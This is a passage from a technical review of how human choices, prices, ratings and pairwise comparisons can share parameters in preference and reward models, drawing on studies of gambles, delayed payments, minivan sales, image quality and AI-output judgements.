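If repeated choices agree 80% of the time, the probability p of choosing the more likely option is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89. Always predicting that option gives the highest possible accuracy, 89%, so a model with 85% accuracy is only about 4 percentage points below the maximum.

This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that people always give the same answer on 60% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. Repeated choices still agree 80% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the best predictor is now right only 80% of the time. An agreement rate of 80% is compatible with any ceiling from 80% to 89%. More repetitions of each pair would narrow this range. People who remember their first answer may repeat it for consistency, which makes the ceiling look too high.

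Ratings and prices have a similar limit. If each answer is a stable value plus independent noise, and two rounds of answers have a correlation of r, the best predictor has a correlation of √r with a single round. Between two modes, the limit is the square root of the product of their repeat correlations. With 0.81 for prices and 0.64 for ratings, two modes that share exactly the same values would have a correlation of 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.70 would leave little room for mode deviations, while 0.40 would suggest that they are large. (The next section looks at the correlations that Collins and James found across their tasks.)

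A model may fall short of the ceiling because it lacks a useful feature or enough training data, rather than because the mode's parameters need more freedom to differ from the shared ones. A more practical benchmark is a separate model trained on as many target answers as possible, since it uses the same features but isn't constrained by sharing across modes.

### Standard errors and leave-one-out methods

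The difference between two models' scores is usually much less uncertain than either score, because the same people are hard to predict under both models. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's data, the deviances for prospect theory had standard deviations of 23 and 29 across people. Treating the two sets of deviances as unrelated would give the 8-point difference a standard error of about 4.7. Their paired test, which first takes the difference for each person, implies a standard error of about 1.5. For TAX, the 3-point difference had a p-value of 0.034, but its Bayes factor of 0.9 was almost no evidence for or against a difference.

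Answers from one person aren't independent, so the developer should add up the score differences within each person before computing the standard error. If many people answer about the same few bets, the bets are a second source of dependence. The result applies only to the modes in the dataset. With three modes, a standard error across modes would mean very little because it would be based on only three differences.

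Leave-one-out validation predicts each answer from all the others. Refitting a Bayesian model thousands of times would be slow, but a shortcut needs only one fit. It takes many draws of the parameters from the full posterior and gives more weight to those under which the left-out answer was unlikely:

Pr(answer | all other answers) ≈ 1 / (average of 1/Pr(answer | draw))

Suppose four draws give an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.38, but the leave-one-out estimate is 0.04, and it is unreliable because nearly all of the sum comes from the last draw. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, a common version of the method, stabilises the largest weights and flags the answers for which the shortcut fails. The developer can then refit the model without those answers.

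Leaving out single answers has the same weakness as a random split, because other answers by the same person and about the same bet remain in the training data. Leave-one-mode-out validation removes a whole mode, refits the model, computes the unseen-mode score, and repeats this for each other mode. Approximating the score without refitting generally fails here because removing a mode changes the posterior too much, but three modes require only three refits.

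### Comparisons made from ratings

Developers often turn ratings into comparisons, for example by recording that a person who gave A five marks and B three prefers A to B. These comparisons are still rating data, because nobody chose between A and B. They cancel a person's offset but keep any attribute weights specific to rating. If they are fitted as a second mode, the estimate of τ may be close to zero because they agree very well with the ratings. If the ratings behind the held-out comparisons are in the training data, the answers are too. Converting ratings also makes the dataset look larger than it is, since five ratings produce ten pairs.

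Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, show that converting ratings to comparisons also loses information. If A is rated zero, C four and B five, the comparisons record that B beat both of the others, but not that it beat C by only one point. They prove that, under their model with three or more rating levels, reducing ratings to a ranking always loses information about the parameters, even if the ranking keeps ties.

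Chen and colleagues then tested two models on film ratings from 234 people, 64 of whom they held out. One modelled the ratings for five films jointly. The other was a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, trained only on the order of the films. The ratings model predicted the held-out comparisons better overall, especially for pairs without a clear favourite, but the ranking model was better calibrated when one film was much more popular. Chen and colleagues computed the held-out comparisons from ratings too, so the result is good evidence for keeping the full ratings but doesn't show that ratings predict choices.

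### Scale convergence

Psychologists had a similar test decades before reward models. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, describe the principle of scale convergence, which requires that the values researchers infer for the same items agree across tasks.

The principle helps when a single task is ambiguous. Suppose people judge how many times more likeable one person is than another. Their answers fit equally well whether we assume they compare by division, or by subtraction with the result reported on a curved scale. But the values inferred under the second assumption are the logarithms of those inferred under the first.

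Hagerty and Birnbaum had 23 students compare people described by adjectives in six tasks, including judgements of ratios, of differences and of ratios of differences. Real ratios and differences would order the pairs differently. For example, 7 and 5 have a larger difference than 2 and 1 but a smaller ratio. But the students' ratio and difference judgements put the pairs in nearly the same order. One set of values reproduced the judgements in all six tasks on the assumption that people always compare two items by subtraction, but not under the rival theory of ratios.

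Requiring the same values to fit several tasks can also rule out a way of combining features. In *Measurement of Stress* (1991), Birnbaum and Sotoodeh asked 95 students to judge ratios, differences and combinations of stressful life events. The ratio and difference judgments gave almost identical values when both were assumed to rely on subtraction. Adding up the events in a combination gave values that conflicted with these, but giving extra weight to the worst event made one scale fit all three tasks. In *Scale convergence and utility measurement* (1992), Birnbaum and Sutton found that buying and selling prices for gambles would require two different utility functions under expected utility theory. A single function worked for most people if the weight on a gamble's smaller payoff depended on whether the person was buying or selling. In a reward model, this corresponds to a shared value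 of money with an attribute weight specific to each mode.

Scale convergence is also a premise of the change-of-process theory, the idea mentioned earlier that people add chance and prize when rating a gamble but multiply them when pricing it. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, assumed that both tasks use the same utility u and the same subjective probability s:

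rating = J(c·s + u)

price = J*(s·u)

J and J* are increasing link functions, and c puts the probabilities on the same scale as the utilities. Groups of about 40 students either rated 36 gambles or stated the most they would pay for each. With 22 parameters, the theory fitted the 144 average answers, leaving at most 1.4% of the variance unexplained in each condition.

One pair of gambles shows how the theory works. The fitted values are c = 20.86, and for each gamble:

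| Gamble | s | u | c·s + u | Average rating | s·u | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% chance of $3 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 21.1 | 55 | 1.45 | $2.03 |
| 5% chance of $56.70 | 0.19 | 11.67 | 15.6 | 42 | 2.22 | $3.12 |

The first gamble has the larger sum and the second has the larger product, so the order reverses although no value has changed.

The theory would be a good candidate for the calibrated score. Ratings alone don't fix the zero point of the utilities. Adding five to every u keeps the sums in the same order but changes the products to 6.1 and 3.2, so the first gamble would get the higher price. A few prices could fix the zero points, and the model could then predict the other prices. Mellers and colleagues fitted all the averages at once and held none out, so their close fit doesn't show how well the theory would predict prices this way.

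Their third experiment also suggests that the rule depends on the set of items as well as the response mode. When the gambles included gains and losses, 67% of the students gave ratings that looked additive. Among other students who also saw gambles with payoffs at or near zero, which make adding look absurd, the share was 37%. A deviation learned for ratings on one set of items may therefore fail on another, and a developer who tests only on similar held-out items won't notice.

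In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (Mellers, Chang and colleagues, 1992), the same 48 people rated the gambles, priced them as buyers and sellers, and stated how strongly they preferred one of a pair. A design like this lets a developer predict a person's prices from their ratings. The reversals persisted in a second experiment, where people played the higher-ranked gambles for money. Scale convergence has also had some success without gambles. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues could keep the utilities for apartments constant between choices and ratings by letting either the weights or the strategies change.

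## Evidence from gambles, delayed payments and purchases

A simple way to test whether modes can share a parameter is to fit it separately in each mode and compare the estimates. If people who are cautious when choosing between gambles are also cautious when pricing them, the two modes can share a measure of caution, perhaps with a different average in each. If the ranking of people changes from mode to mode, a shared parameter will describe few of them well. But noise in the separate estimates also changes the ranking, so a low correlation between modes could reflect either real differences or noise.

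### Risk aversion and randomness

Collins and James, whose joint model missed most of the usual reversals in cash prices, also fitted each task on its own. They used two parameters per person. The first, ρ, is risk aversion, which bends the satisfaction u that a person gets from a sum of money x:

u(x) = x^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

When ρ is zero, a gamble is worth its average payoff. A positive ρ makes it worth less, and a negative ρ makes it worth more. The second parameter, α, determines how predictable the person's choices are. They are random when α is zero and become more predictable as α rises.

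The three tasks were choices between bets, cash prices and probability answers (the chance of winning that would make a bet worth a given sum). Collins and James left out three of the 60 participants, who always answered at an end of the scale in at least one of the pricing tasks. For the rest, they computed Spearman correlations, which compare how two sets of estimates rank the same people:

| Tasks compared | Correlation in risk aversion | Correlation in randomness |
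|---|---|---|
| Cash prices and probability answers | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Cash prices and choices | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Probability answers and choices | −0.06 | 0.35 |

None of the correlations in risk aversion differs reliably from zero, while all three in randomness do.

Typical risk aversion also differed between response modes. The individual estimates that Collins and James (2015) list in *Supplement to "Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals"* give a median ρ of −0.06 for cash prices, 0.08 for probability answers and 0.42 for choices. The gap between prices and choices is large enough to reverse the ranking of two bets. With ρ at 0.42, a 70% chance of $12 is worth a sure $6.49 and a 25% chance of $40 is worth $3.66. With ρ at −0.06, the same bets are worth $8.57 and $10.82.

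The estimates suggest giving each person one level of randomness, multiplied by a factor for each mode, and letting risk aversion differ between modes. This is nearly the opposite of the noise-only model, which shares the values and lets the noise vary. However, α absorbs every departure from the fitted model, so someone who always follows a different rule will look random in all three tasks.

Collins and James also split their participants by α. In the more consistent half, the usual reversal between choices and cash prices occurred in 37% of cases and the opposite one in less than 1%. In the less consistent half, the figures were 53% and 7%. Noise therefore adds reversals, but even the more consistent participants reversed almost entirely in the usual direction.

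A developer who trusts the response mode that agrees best with choices may pick one with more errors. Probability answers produced fewer reversals than cash prices did, but participants made more plain mistakes when giving them. Each task included two checks with an obvious right answer, such as the price of a guaranteed $12. In the probability task, 30% of participants missed both checks by more than a percentage point. In the cash task, 17% missed both by more than a cent.

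### How much noise could hide

The earlier ceiling on correlations between noisy answers applies to fitted parameters too. If the errors in the two modes are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁·r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates, meaning the share of each set's variance that comes from real differences between people. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will show up as 0.4, a drop that statisticians call attenuation.

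A simulation in the supplement shows roughly how much noise in the answers lowers the correlations. Collins and James treated the fitted parameters as true, generated new answers from them and fitted the parameters again. On average, the three correlations in randomness fell from 0.64, 0.38 and 0.35 to 0.50, 0.27 and 0.26. One round of answer noise removed about a quarter of each correlation, and the original estimates already contained one such round. If the errors are independent and both tasks in a pair are equally reliable, these drops imply reliabilities between 0.59 and 0.72, and true correlations of about 0.89, 0.65 and 0.51. Randomness is probably a more stable trait than the raw correlations suggest, particularly across the two pricing tasks.

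The same correction makes little difference for risk aversion, because dividing a correlation near zero by the reliability leaves it near zero. The remaining doubt comes from the sample size, since a rank correlation from 57 people has a 95% margin of about 0.27 in either direction. The table shows the true correlation that the upper end of each interval would correspond to at two levels of reliability.

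| Tasks compared | Upper end of interval | True correlation if reliability is 0.6 | True correlation if reliability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash prices and probability answers | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Cash prices and choices | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Probability answers and choices | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

A strong shared trait is unlikely if the estimates of risk aversion are about as reliable as those of randomness, but if they are much less reliable, there could be one that the data don't show. Some of the estimates look unreliable. Four people had a ρ below −3 in cash prices, which means they would want more than $28 for a 25% chance of $40. In choices, the same four had values between 0.40 and 0.96.

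The formula also assumes that errors in one task are unrelated to errors in the other, which may be false for the two pricing tasks. A person who is neutral toward risk but tends to name high numbers might price a 50% chance of $40 at $24 instead of $20, which looks like a taste for risk. Asked what chance of $40 is worth $20, the same person might say 60% instead of 50%, which looks like caution. This habit pushes the two estimates in opposite directions and could cancel out a trait that they share. But it can't explain the last two rows, because people don't name numbers when they choose. Those rows are therefore better evidence that risk aversion doesn't carry over.

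A joint hierarchical fit would estimate the correlation directly from all the answers. One version splits the risk aversion of person i in mode m in the same way as the earlier formula for attribute weights:

ρᵢₘ = ρₘ + tᵢ + eᵢₘ

where ρₘ is the average for the mode, tᵢ is the person's shared trait and eᵢₘ is that person's own deviation in the mode. If the traits have standard deviation σ and the deviations have standard deviation τ, the true correlation between two modes is σ²/(σ² + τ²). The likelihood accounts for the noise in the answers, so nobody has to correct for it afterwards. A person whose prices hardly determine ρ has little influence on the result, and the three excluded participants could be included.

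This version can't produce a negative correlation, because variances are never negative. To allow for one, a developer has to estimate a separate covariance for each pair of modes. A joint fit also wouldn't make up for the small sample. With a reliability of 0.6, the interval for the correlation between cash prices and choices would still run from roughly −0.5 to 0.4. Settling the question would take more people, or more answers from each.

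### Values inferred from repeated choices

These correlations don't show whether the choices or the prices are out of line with people's other answers. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) used a sure sum of money to find out. For example, someone might choose the P-bet but price it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. They would then choose between each bet and a sure $4. If they take the $4 over the $-bet, they overpriced the $-bet. If they take the P-bet over the $4, they underpriced the P-bet. If they do neither, they prefer the $-bet to $4, $4 to the P-bet and the P-bet to the $-bet, which is a circle that no single set of values can fit.

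According to Loomes and Pogrebna, Tversky and colleagues concluded that the effect came mainly from overpricing of the $-bet and less from underpricing of the P-bet, with perhaps 5% to 10% due to circular choices. On this account, one set of values can fit nearly all the choices, and prices need a correction mostly for long shots.

Loomes and Pogrebna had two reservations about this diagnosis. In the 1990 experiment, only the order of a person's two prices affected the payment, so participants had no incentive to get the amounts right. The sure sums were also fixed in advance, and a fixed sum can reveal circular choices only if it falls between the values a person places on the two bets.

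A fixed sum can also make noise look like circular choice. Loomes and Pogrebna describe 100 identical people who are indifferent between the two bets and value both at the same sum, but whose choices involving the $-bet are more variable. When offered a somewhat higher sum, they choose the $-bet over it 27% of the time and the P-bet over it 7% of the time. The probability of circular choices is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%, in the usual direction and 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 3%, in the opposite direction. A researcher would see this imbalance even though nobody's underlying preferences are circular.

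To avoid this, Loomes and Pogrebna located each person's point of indifference. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between each of two bets (a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40) and nine sums of money, four times per sum. Only ten people had points of indifference that contradicted the bet they chose more often. Nine of these contradictions were in the usual direction, but the largest was only £1.50. In the second experiment, described earlier, the split was 12 to one among 184 people. Treating choice as probabilistic therefore removes most reversals, provided the values also come from choices.

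The reversals returned when the 184 people valued the bets directly, even though the experimenters had made that task as similar to choosing as they could. Participants moved a slider that always started at zero, and the instructions never mentioned prices, buying or selling. Even for the P-bet, the average stated value was higher than the value inferred from choices, which conflicts with the finding that people underprice P-bets. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as the baseline for overvaluation only for convenience, and take no position on which answers reflect what people truly want.

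Their data also allow a much clearer test of attenuation than the estimates of risk aversion do. One measure is how much more a person says the $-bet is worth than the P-bet. This gap is measured very reliably, since it correlated at 0.89 with the same person's gap for a second pair of bets. Its correlation with the gap inferred from the person's choices was 0.005, and with 184 people the population correlation could hardly be above 0.15. Noise could hide a true correlation of 0.8 only if it made up more than 95% of the variance in the choice-based gaps.

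The choice-based design could not rank people who valued the $-bet below about £4, because £4 was the lowest sum offered. People chose even that sum over the bet 29% of the time. This weakness is unlikely to explain a correlation so close to zero.

So how much a person overprices long shots seems to be a stable trait that can't be inferred from their choices. The hierarchical model would represent it as a personal deviation in the prize weight for pricing, shared across all bets. A few of a person's prices should improve predictions of their other prices, while more of their choices would help very little.

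### Delayed payments

Tversky and colleagues also studied delayed payments. In one example recounted by Kvam and colleagues, more than half of the participants chose $2,500 in five years over $3,550 in ten, but asked a higher price for the $3,550. Nobody received these sums. Kvam and colleagues used payments of up to $30 with delays of up to a year, and paid out some of the smaller ones. They recruited 46 people online and kept 38 after removing those who failed attention checks or repeatedly gave answers that made no sense. Participants made 88 choices and stated 175 buying prices for the same options.

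The earlier test of these data against one half was inconclusive. But people priced the larger, later payment higher 54% of the time and chose it 32% of the time, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 36). Across the 88 pairs, the share of people who chose the later payment correlated at 0.38 with the share who priced it higher. Only five pairs reversed in the opposite direction.

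This correlation is across pairs of payments, while those of Collins and James are across people. Pairs that make waiting attractive in one mode tend to do so in the other, which supports some sharing of values, but the correlation doesn't show whether people who are patient when choosing are also patient when pricing. Noise probably lowers this correlation less than theirs because each share is an average over 38 people. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both modes, noise makes up at most a sixth of their variance, and correcting for it raises the correlation only to about 0.45.

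Kvam and colleagues then fitted a standard model of discounting to each mode. It gives a payment of x after a delay t the value

v = x / (1 + kt)

where a higher k means less patience. The group estimate of log k was −0.04 for choices and −7.14 for prices. If the logarithm is natural and delays are in days, k is 0.96 in choices and 0.0008 in prices. For $15 in 40 days and $20 in 70 days, the choice estimate gives values of 38 and 29 cents. The price estimate gives $14.54 and $18.95.

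The size of this gap is less trustworthy than its direction. The estimate from choices values $20 in 70 days at 29 cents, a price nobody would accept. Choices depend only on differences in value relative to noise, so they tie the values to dollars only loosely. At such a high k and such long delays, doubling k roughly halves every value, and a choice rule twice as sensitive to value would then predict nearly the same choices. The estimate from prices uses the amounts people named, but payment depended only on the order of their prices, as in the 1990 experiment. Its interval is also wide. At the upper end, log k is −2.83, and the $15 payment is again worth more than the $20 one. A developer should let the discount rate differ between modes but shouldn't use these two numbers to set the between-mode spread.

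*Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* found the same reversal for gains. For losses, people chose the larger, later loss but favoured the smaller, sooner one when bidding. In both cases, people gave more weight to the amount and less to the delay when bidding than when choosing. A lower k in pricing would produce both reversals, so gains and losses may not need separate mode deviations.

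Researchers disagree about whether a model needs mode-specific parameters. Kvam and Sokratous (2021) took an earlier model of pricing, in which a price builds up over time, and extended it to delayed payments. The extended model predicted the reversals with one set of parameters for choosing and pricing, because it used a different response process for each. If this is right, the two modes can share values, and models should let them differ in how they turn those values into answers.

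A later preprint, *Cognitive Mechanisms of Subjective Value in Multi-Attribute Pricing*, is less optimistic, concluding that a common representation of value may remain elusive. It covers risky and delayed payments, gains and losses, buying and selling, and several levels of time pressure. For each participant, the researchers tested whether changes between conditions came from anchoring, response caution, probability weighting or discounting, then fitted all of the person's data with the best combination. Discounting and risk aversion played a part in both choosing and pricing, but anchoring and sensitivity to payoffs differed between the two. Another version of the abstract adds that in pricing, people anchored on the payoff and responded more strongly to large payoffs.

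The two results are partly compatible, because a model can predict the direction of reversals and still fit individual people worse than a freer one. The preprint's findings suggest sharing discounting and risk aversion while freeing the anchor and the payoff weight. This fits the stable inflation of long shots in Loomes and Pogrebna's data but is harder to reconcile with Collins and James's risk aversion estimates. Their model had no separate parameter for anchoring, so an anchor on the prize would have appeared as a taste for risk. A drawback of switches is that four of them allow 16 combinations for a single pair of conditions, so with limited data the combination selected for a given person may be due to chance. A sparse prior such as the spike-and-slab would average over the combinations instead of picking one.

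Reversal rates from such experiments are also a poor guide to ordinary options. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* notes that reversals can exceed 50% for pairs designed to produce them. In Kvam and colleagues' data, choices and prices agreed best when the payments differed by about $2 to $8 and the delays by 20 to 100 days. A prior for τ based only on specially designed pairs would probably be too wide for most datasets.

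### Survey choices and minivan sales

Companies face a similar problem when they use surveys to predict sales. *Reality Check* (Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg, 2008) combined hypothetical choices with real purchases of minivans. Both sources record choices, so the two modes differ more in setting than in the form of the answer. In the General Motors survey, 199 people each made 12 choices among three minivans described by price, styling and brand. The market data covered 6,870 people who had each bought one of the 12 minivans on sale. The researchers fitted the model to 2,356 of these buyers and held out the other 4,514.

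No buyer needed to appear in both sources. The model links them through personal characteristics:

wₙ = w₀ + Δzₙ + eₙ

Here wₙ holds person n's attribute weights, zₙ holds the person's characteristics, and the matrix Δ describes how characteristics relate to weights. The survey and the market share w₀ and Δ, and a scale parameter lets one source be noisier than the other. Two people with the same characteristics therefore have the same expected weights, even if one is in the survey and the other is in the market. This noise-only model still allows the average buyer to differ from the average survey respondent.

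The characteristics were income, children in the household and 25 groups of reasons for buying, such as warranty or fuel economy. The survey had recorded only whether there were children in the household, so the model inferred the rest, partly from each respondent's choices. Such information matters most for buyers, who supply one choice each. In a simulation by Feit and colleagues, including five characteristics instead of none cut the mean squared error in buyers' weights from 4.04 to 2.15 for one attribute and from 3.33 to 1.92 for another.

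They compared four methods of predicting the held-out purchases. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities each method assigned to the minivans people bought.

| Model | Held-out log score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and purchases, with characteristics | −9,689 | 11.7% |
| Survey and purchases, without characteristics | −11,100 | 8.6% |
| Market shares only | −11,180 | 8.4% |
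| Survey only | −12,019 | 7.0% |

The full model beat the survey-only model by 2,330 points, or about 0.52 per purchase, which means it assigned each purchase 1.7 times the probability on average. The survey-only model did worse than giving each of the 12 minivans an equal 8.3% chance. Feit and colleagues again reported in the journal version of the study that the full model predicted held-out purchases better than a survey-only model or one without personal characteristics.

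However, the comparison mixes two changes. Adding the purchases without the characteristics gained 919 points, which brought the model only slightly above the market shares. Adding the characteristics gained another 1,411. The model also predicted what held-out buyers had bought from the reasons they ticked after the purchase, some of which may be justifications of the choice. A company predicting the sales of a new minivan wouldn't have these reasons for each future customer.

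The study also doesn't measure the transfer gain from survey answers to purchases, because Feit and colleagues didn't report a model with the same attributes and characteristics fitted to purchases alone. They showed only that purchases improve a model built on survey answers. The survey probably does help with attributes that hardly vary on the market. If every minivan with a navigation system also has a rear camera, sales data can't separate the effects of the two features, but a survey can describe a minivan with only one of them. Even a large gain wouldn't remove a bias that the two sources might share.

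The changes in the weights are more informative than the total score for deciding what to share. When the purchase data were added to the survey data, the weights for price and styling hardly changed, apart from the difference in scale, but many of the brand weights changed a lot. Feit and colleagues suggest that people report general attitudes to a brand in a survey but learn about its actual products when they shop. Price and styling therefore look like good candidates for shared weights, while brands may need mode deviations.

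The joint model had no such deviations, yet it fit the survey data only slightly worse than the survey-only model. Its log score was −2,325, compared with −2,249 for the survey-only model, a loss of 0.03 per choice. Each respondent had made 12 choices, which let individual weights move away from the shared average where necessary. These scores are for the answers used in fitting, so the loss on new survey answers could be different.

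Feit and colleagues propose partial pooling as an extension. With data from many retailers or many surveys, w₀ and Δ could vary between sources around a common average, and each source's estimates would move toward that average by an amount that depends on how many people the source covers. With only one survey and one market, the prior would largely determine how far the brand weights could differ.

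## Evidence from ratings and comparisons of images and AI outputs

The best evidence for giving modes little freedom to differ comes from ratings and comparisons of image quality. These two modes should share nearly everything if any two do, because someone judging a compressed photo has no prize to anchor on and no money scale to favour one feature. Ratings and comparisons of AI outputs seem to agree less, although much of the apparent conflict comes from ties and noise.

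### One quality scale for images

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, gave each image a single latent quality q, which explains both kinds of answer. For comparisons they used the normal curve:

Pr(choose A over B) = Φ((q(A) − q(B)) / (√2·σ))

They set σ to 1.05, so that a gap of one unit means 75% of people pick the better image and a gap of two units means 91% do. A rating m is related to the same quality by a straight line:

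a·m + b = q + error, where the error has standard deviation a·c·σ

The numbers a and b convert marks into units of quality, and c sets how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons. In the ordering of freedoms, this model has an offset, a scale and a noise level. However, a and b are included only because marks and choice probabilities have no common unit, so apart from that conversion it is a noise-only model.

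Two sets of human data support the straight line. In the first, people rated and compared 60 compressed videos, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the qualities inferred from comparisons. The second is TID2013, a collection of more than 3,000 photos with distortions such as blur and noise. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 22 people rate 175 of its images, dropped one person as an outlier, and found a correlation of 0.90. The points followed a line except at the very bottom, where comparisons implied worse quality than ratings did. A link that flattens near the end of the scale would produce this bend, but the researchers thought a few extreme images were too little evidence for a curve.

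Noise in the ratings explains only a small part of why the second correlation is 0.90 rather than 1. With c at 1.24, the estimate for these photos, one person's rating has an error of about 1.3 units. Averaging over 21 people and subtracting their average for the undistorted original leaves an error of about 0.4. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of 2 units, that error would lower the correlation only to 0.98. The rest must come from errors in the comparisons, the bend at the bottom, or item-specific biases, such as a kind of distortion that bothers people more in one mode than in the other.

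The noisier mode also changes from task to task. The estimate of c was 1.5 for the videos, but 0.8 for LIVE, another collection of distorted photos, where ratings were the more precise mode. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also reanalysed four older experiments in which the questions had correct answers:

| Task | Rating noise relative to comparison noise (c) | Error, ratings only | Error, comparisons only | Error, both |
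|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Ages of people in photos | 0.76 | 0.44 | – | 0.39 |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Combining ratings and comparisons helped with distances and ages. For the other two tasks, the combined error was between the errors of the two separate modes, because the worse mode made the combined estimates less accurate than the better mode alone. The ages have no comparison-only result because the compared photos fell into separate groups that only the ratings linked.

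For the videos and for TID2013, though, adding ratings hardly changed the scale, and the combined version had a correlation above 0.99 with the one from comparisons alone. The data therefore show that a straight line describes the relationship well, but they provide little evidence of how much ratings improve predictions of comparisons.

### Newer models with a single value

Two 2026 studies build on this idea. The SCoRa model, from Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score θ₀ the model learns:

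Pr(rating = t) is proportional to g(t)·exp(t·(θ − θ₀))

Here θ is the item's score, and g is the distribution of answers for an item at the threshold θ₀. Comparisons follow the same formula, except that the other item's score replaces θ₀ and g may differ. An item's score is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights in both modes. The threshold is an offset, and the choice of g determines the link function. For example, if ratings run from −1 to 1 and g is flat, the average rating is 0.31 for an item one unit above the threshold, 0.67 at three units and 0.83 at six. The choice of g, not the data, determines the shape of this curve, including how it flattens at the top.

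*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* also addresses which kind of answer to ask for next, a choice SCoRa leaves to the user. Its algorithm uses most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then asks evaluators to compare the items near the cutoff.

Neither study collected new human answers. Fageot and colleagues generated ratings and comparisons of 100 items from the model itself. When they picked the items at random, either mode alone recovered the scores about as well as a mixture. Mixing helped when the top items mattered most and early ratings determined which items to compare. In one such setup, a correlation weighted toward the top items rose from around 0.6 with a single mode to over 0.9 with both. Using anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget for comparisons worked about equally well.

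These gains assume that both modes reflect the same scores. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* tests the effect of wrong assumptions, but only about noise and thresholds. The most harmful error was to assume that ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, when the true figures were 85% and 90%. This raised the loss from choosing the wrong items by 41% with 80 items and by 74% with 160. No test let the two modes rank the items differently. The study relies on Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for the claim that one utility fits human data.

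The simulations where mixing helped assumed that a comparison takes three to eight times as much effort as a rating. But people in the TID2013 experiments needed 7.7 seconds per rating and 3.4 per comparison. The assumption is more plausible for long texts, where reading takes most of the time.

If adaptive questioning compares top items almost exclusively, the developer can't find out whether the modes agree about mediocre ones.

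### How often ratings and rankings conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported much more disagreement for text. They had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, judge answers written by a small language model. In one mode, the judge rated single answers from one to seven. In the other, called ranking, the judge saw two answers and picked the better one or declared them equal. A pair counted as consistent only if the ratings implied exactly the same verdict as the ranking, including ties. The results cover 500 pairs for people and 42,000 for the AI judge:

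| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both modes | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one mode only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The inconsistency of about 60% therefore comes mostly from pairs that were tied in one mode and not the other. For people, the two modes favored opposite items in 14% of all pairs, but in 34% of the pairs for which both modes gave a clear winner.

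Ties can arise for reasons unrelated to preference. Many answers get the same mark on a seven-point scale, while a direct comparison lets the judge act on a slight difference. Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's ratings to make a reference label and rounded the result, so 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5. For the AI judge, they recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order of the answers, so these ties reflect position bias as much as indifference.

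Noise can explain the remaining disagreement between modes. Suppose both modes reflect the same difference in value, noise makes up three quarters of the variance in each response, and judges declare a tie in the closest 40% of cases. The modes would then disagree on 59% of pairs, with reversals on 12%. These figures are close to the human results, even though values in this example don't depend on the mode.

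The study also measured agreement within a mode. One person's ranking agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Ratings and rankings agreed 63.1% of the time by the same rule, but that comparison used groups of three on both sides, so it should contain less noise. A rough calculation assuming normally distributed errors suggests that two new groups of three would disagree on about 54% of pairs even if both were ranking. The mode itself would then account for only about five of the 59 percentage points of disagreement, and even those may partly reflect the fact that different people did the rating and the ranking.

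A third test kept the seven-point scale but showed the two answers together. Preferences from these ratings disagreed with those from single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Since the scale was the same, the disagreement seems to come from seeing the answers side by side. But Bansal and colleagues don't break down ties for this test or report how often repeated single ratings disagree with each other. If that rate were 50%, seeing the answers side by side would account for only 8 percentage points.

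Better evidence for a real difference comes from the effect of feedback on an AI system's answers. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to 553 new instructions. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the ranking-based model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-based model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the ranking-based model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-based model's was 5.0. Each model did relatively better when people evaluated answers in the mode it was trained on, which symmetric noise wouldn't produce. However, the ranking-based model's advantage shifted by 6.6 points between the two evaluations, and the standard error of that shift could be as large as 4, so the result is only suggestive.

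It is also unclear which attribute weights would differ between modes. Bansal and colleagues describe cases where people gave dense answers higher ratings but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In another example, people preferred the dense answer in a comparison but rated it lower. A few examples that point in opposite directions can't establish a mode deviation for density.

### Style in AI judgements

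*Pairwise or Pointwise?* comes closer to isolating one attribute. The researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers an AI judge preferred, then made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Across four open-weight judges, this reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons, but about 9% of those inferred from scores given to each answer separately.

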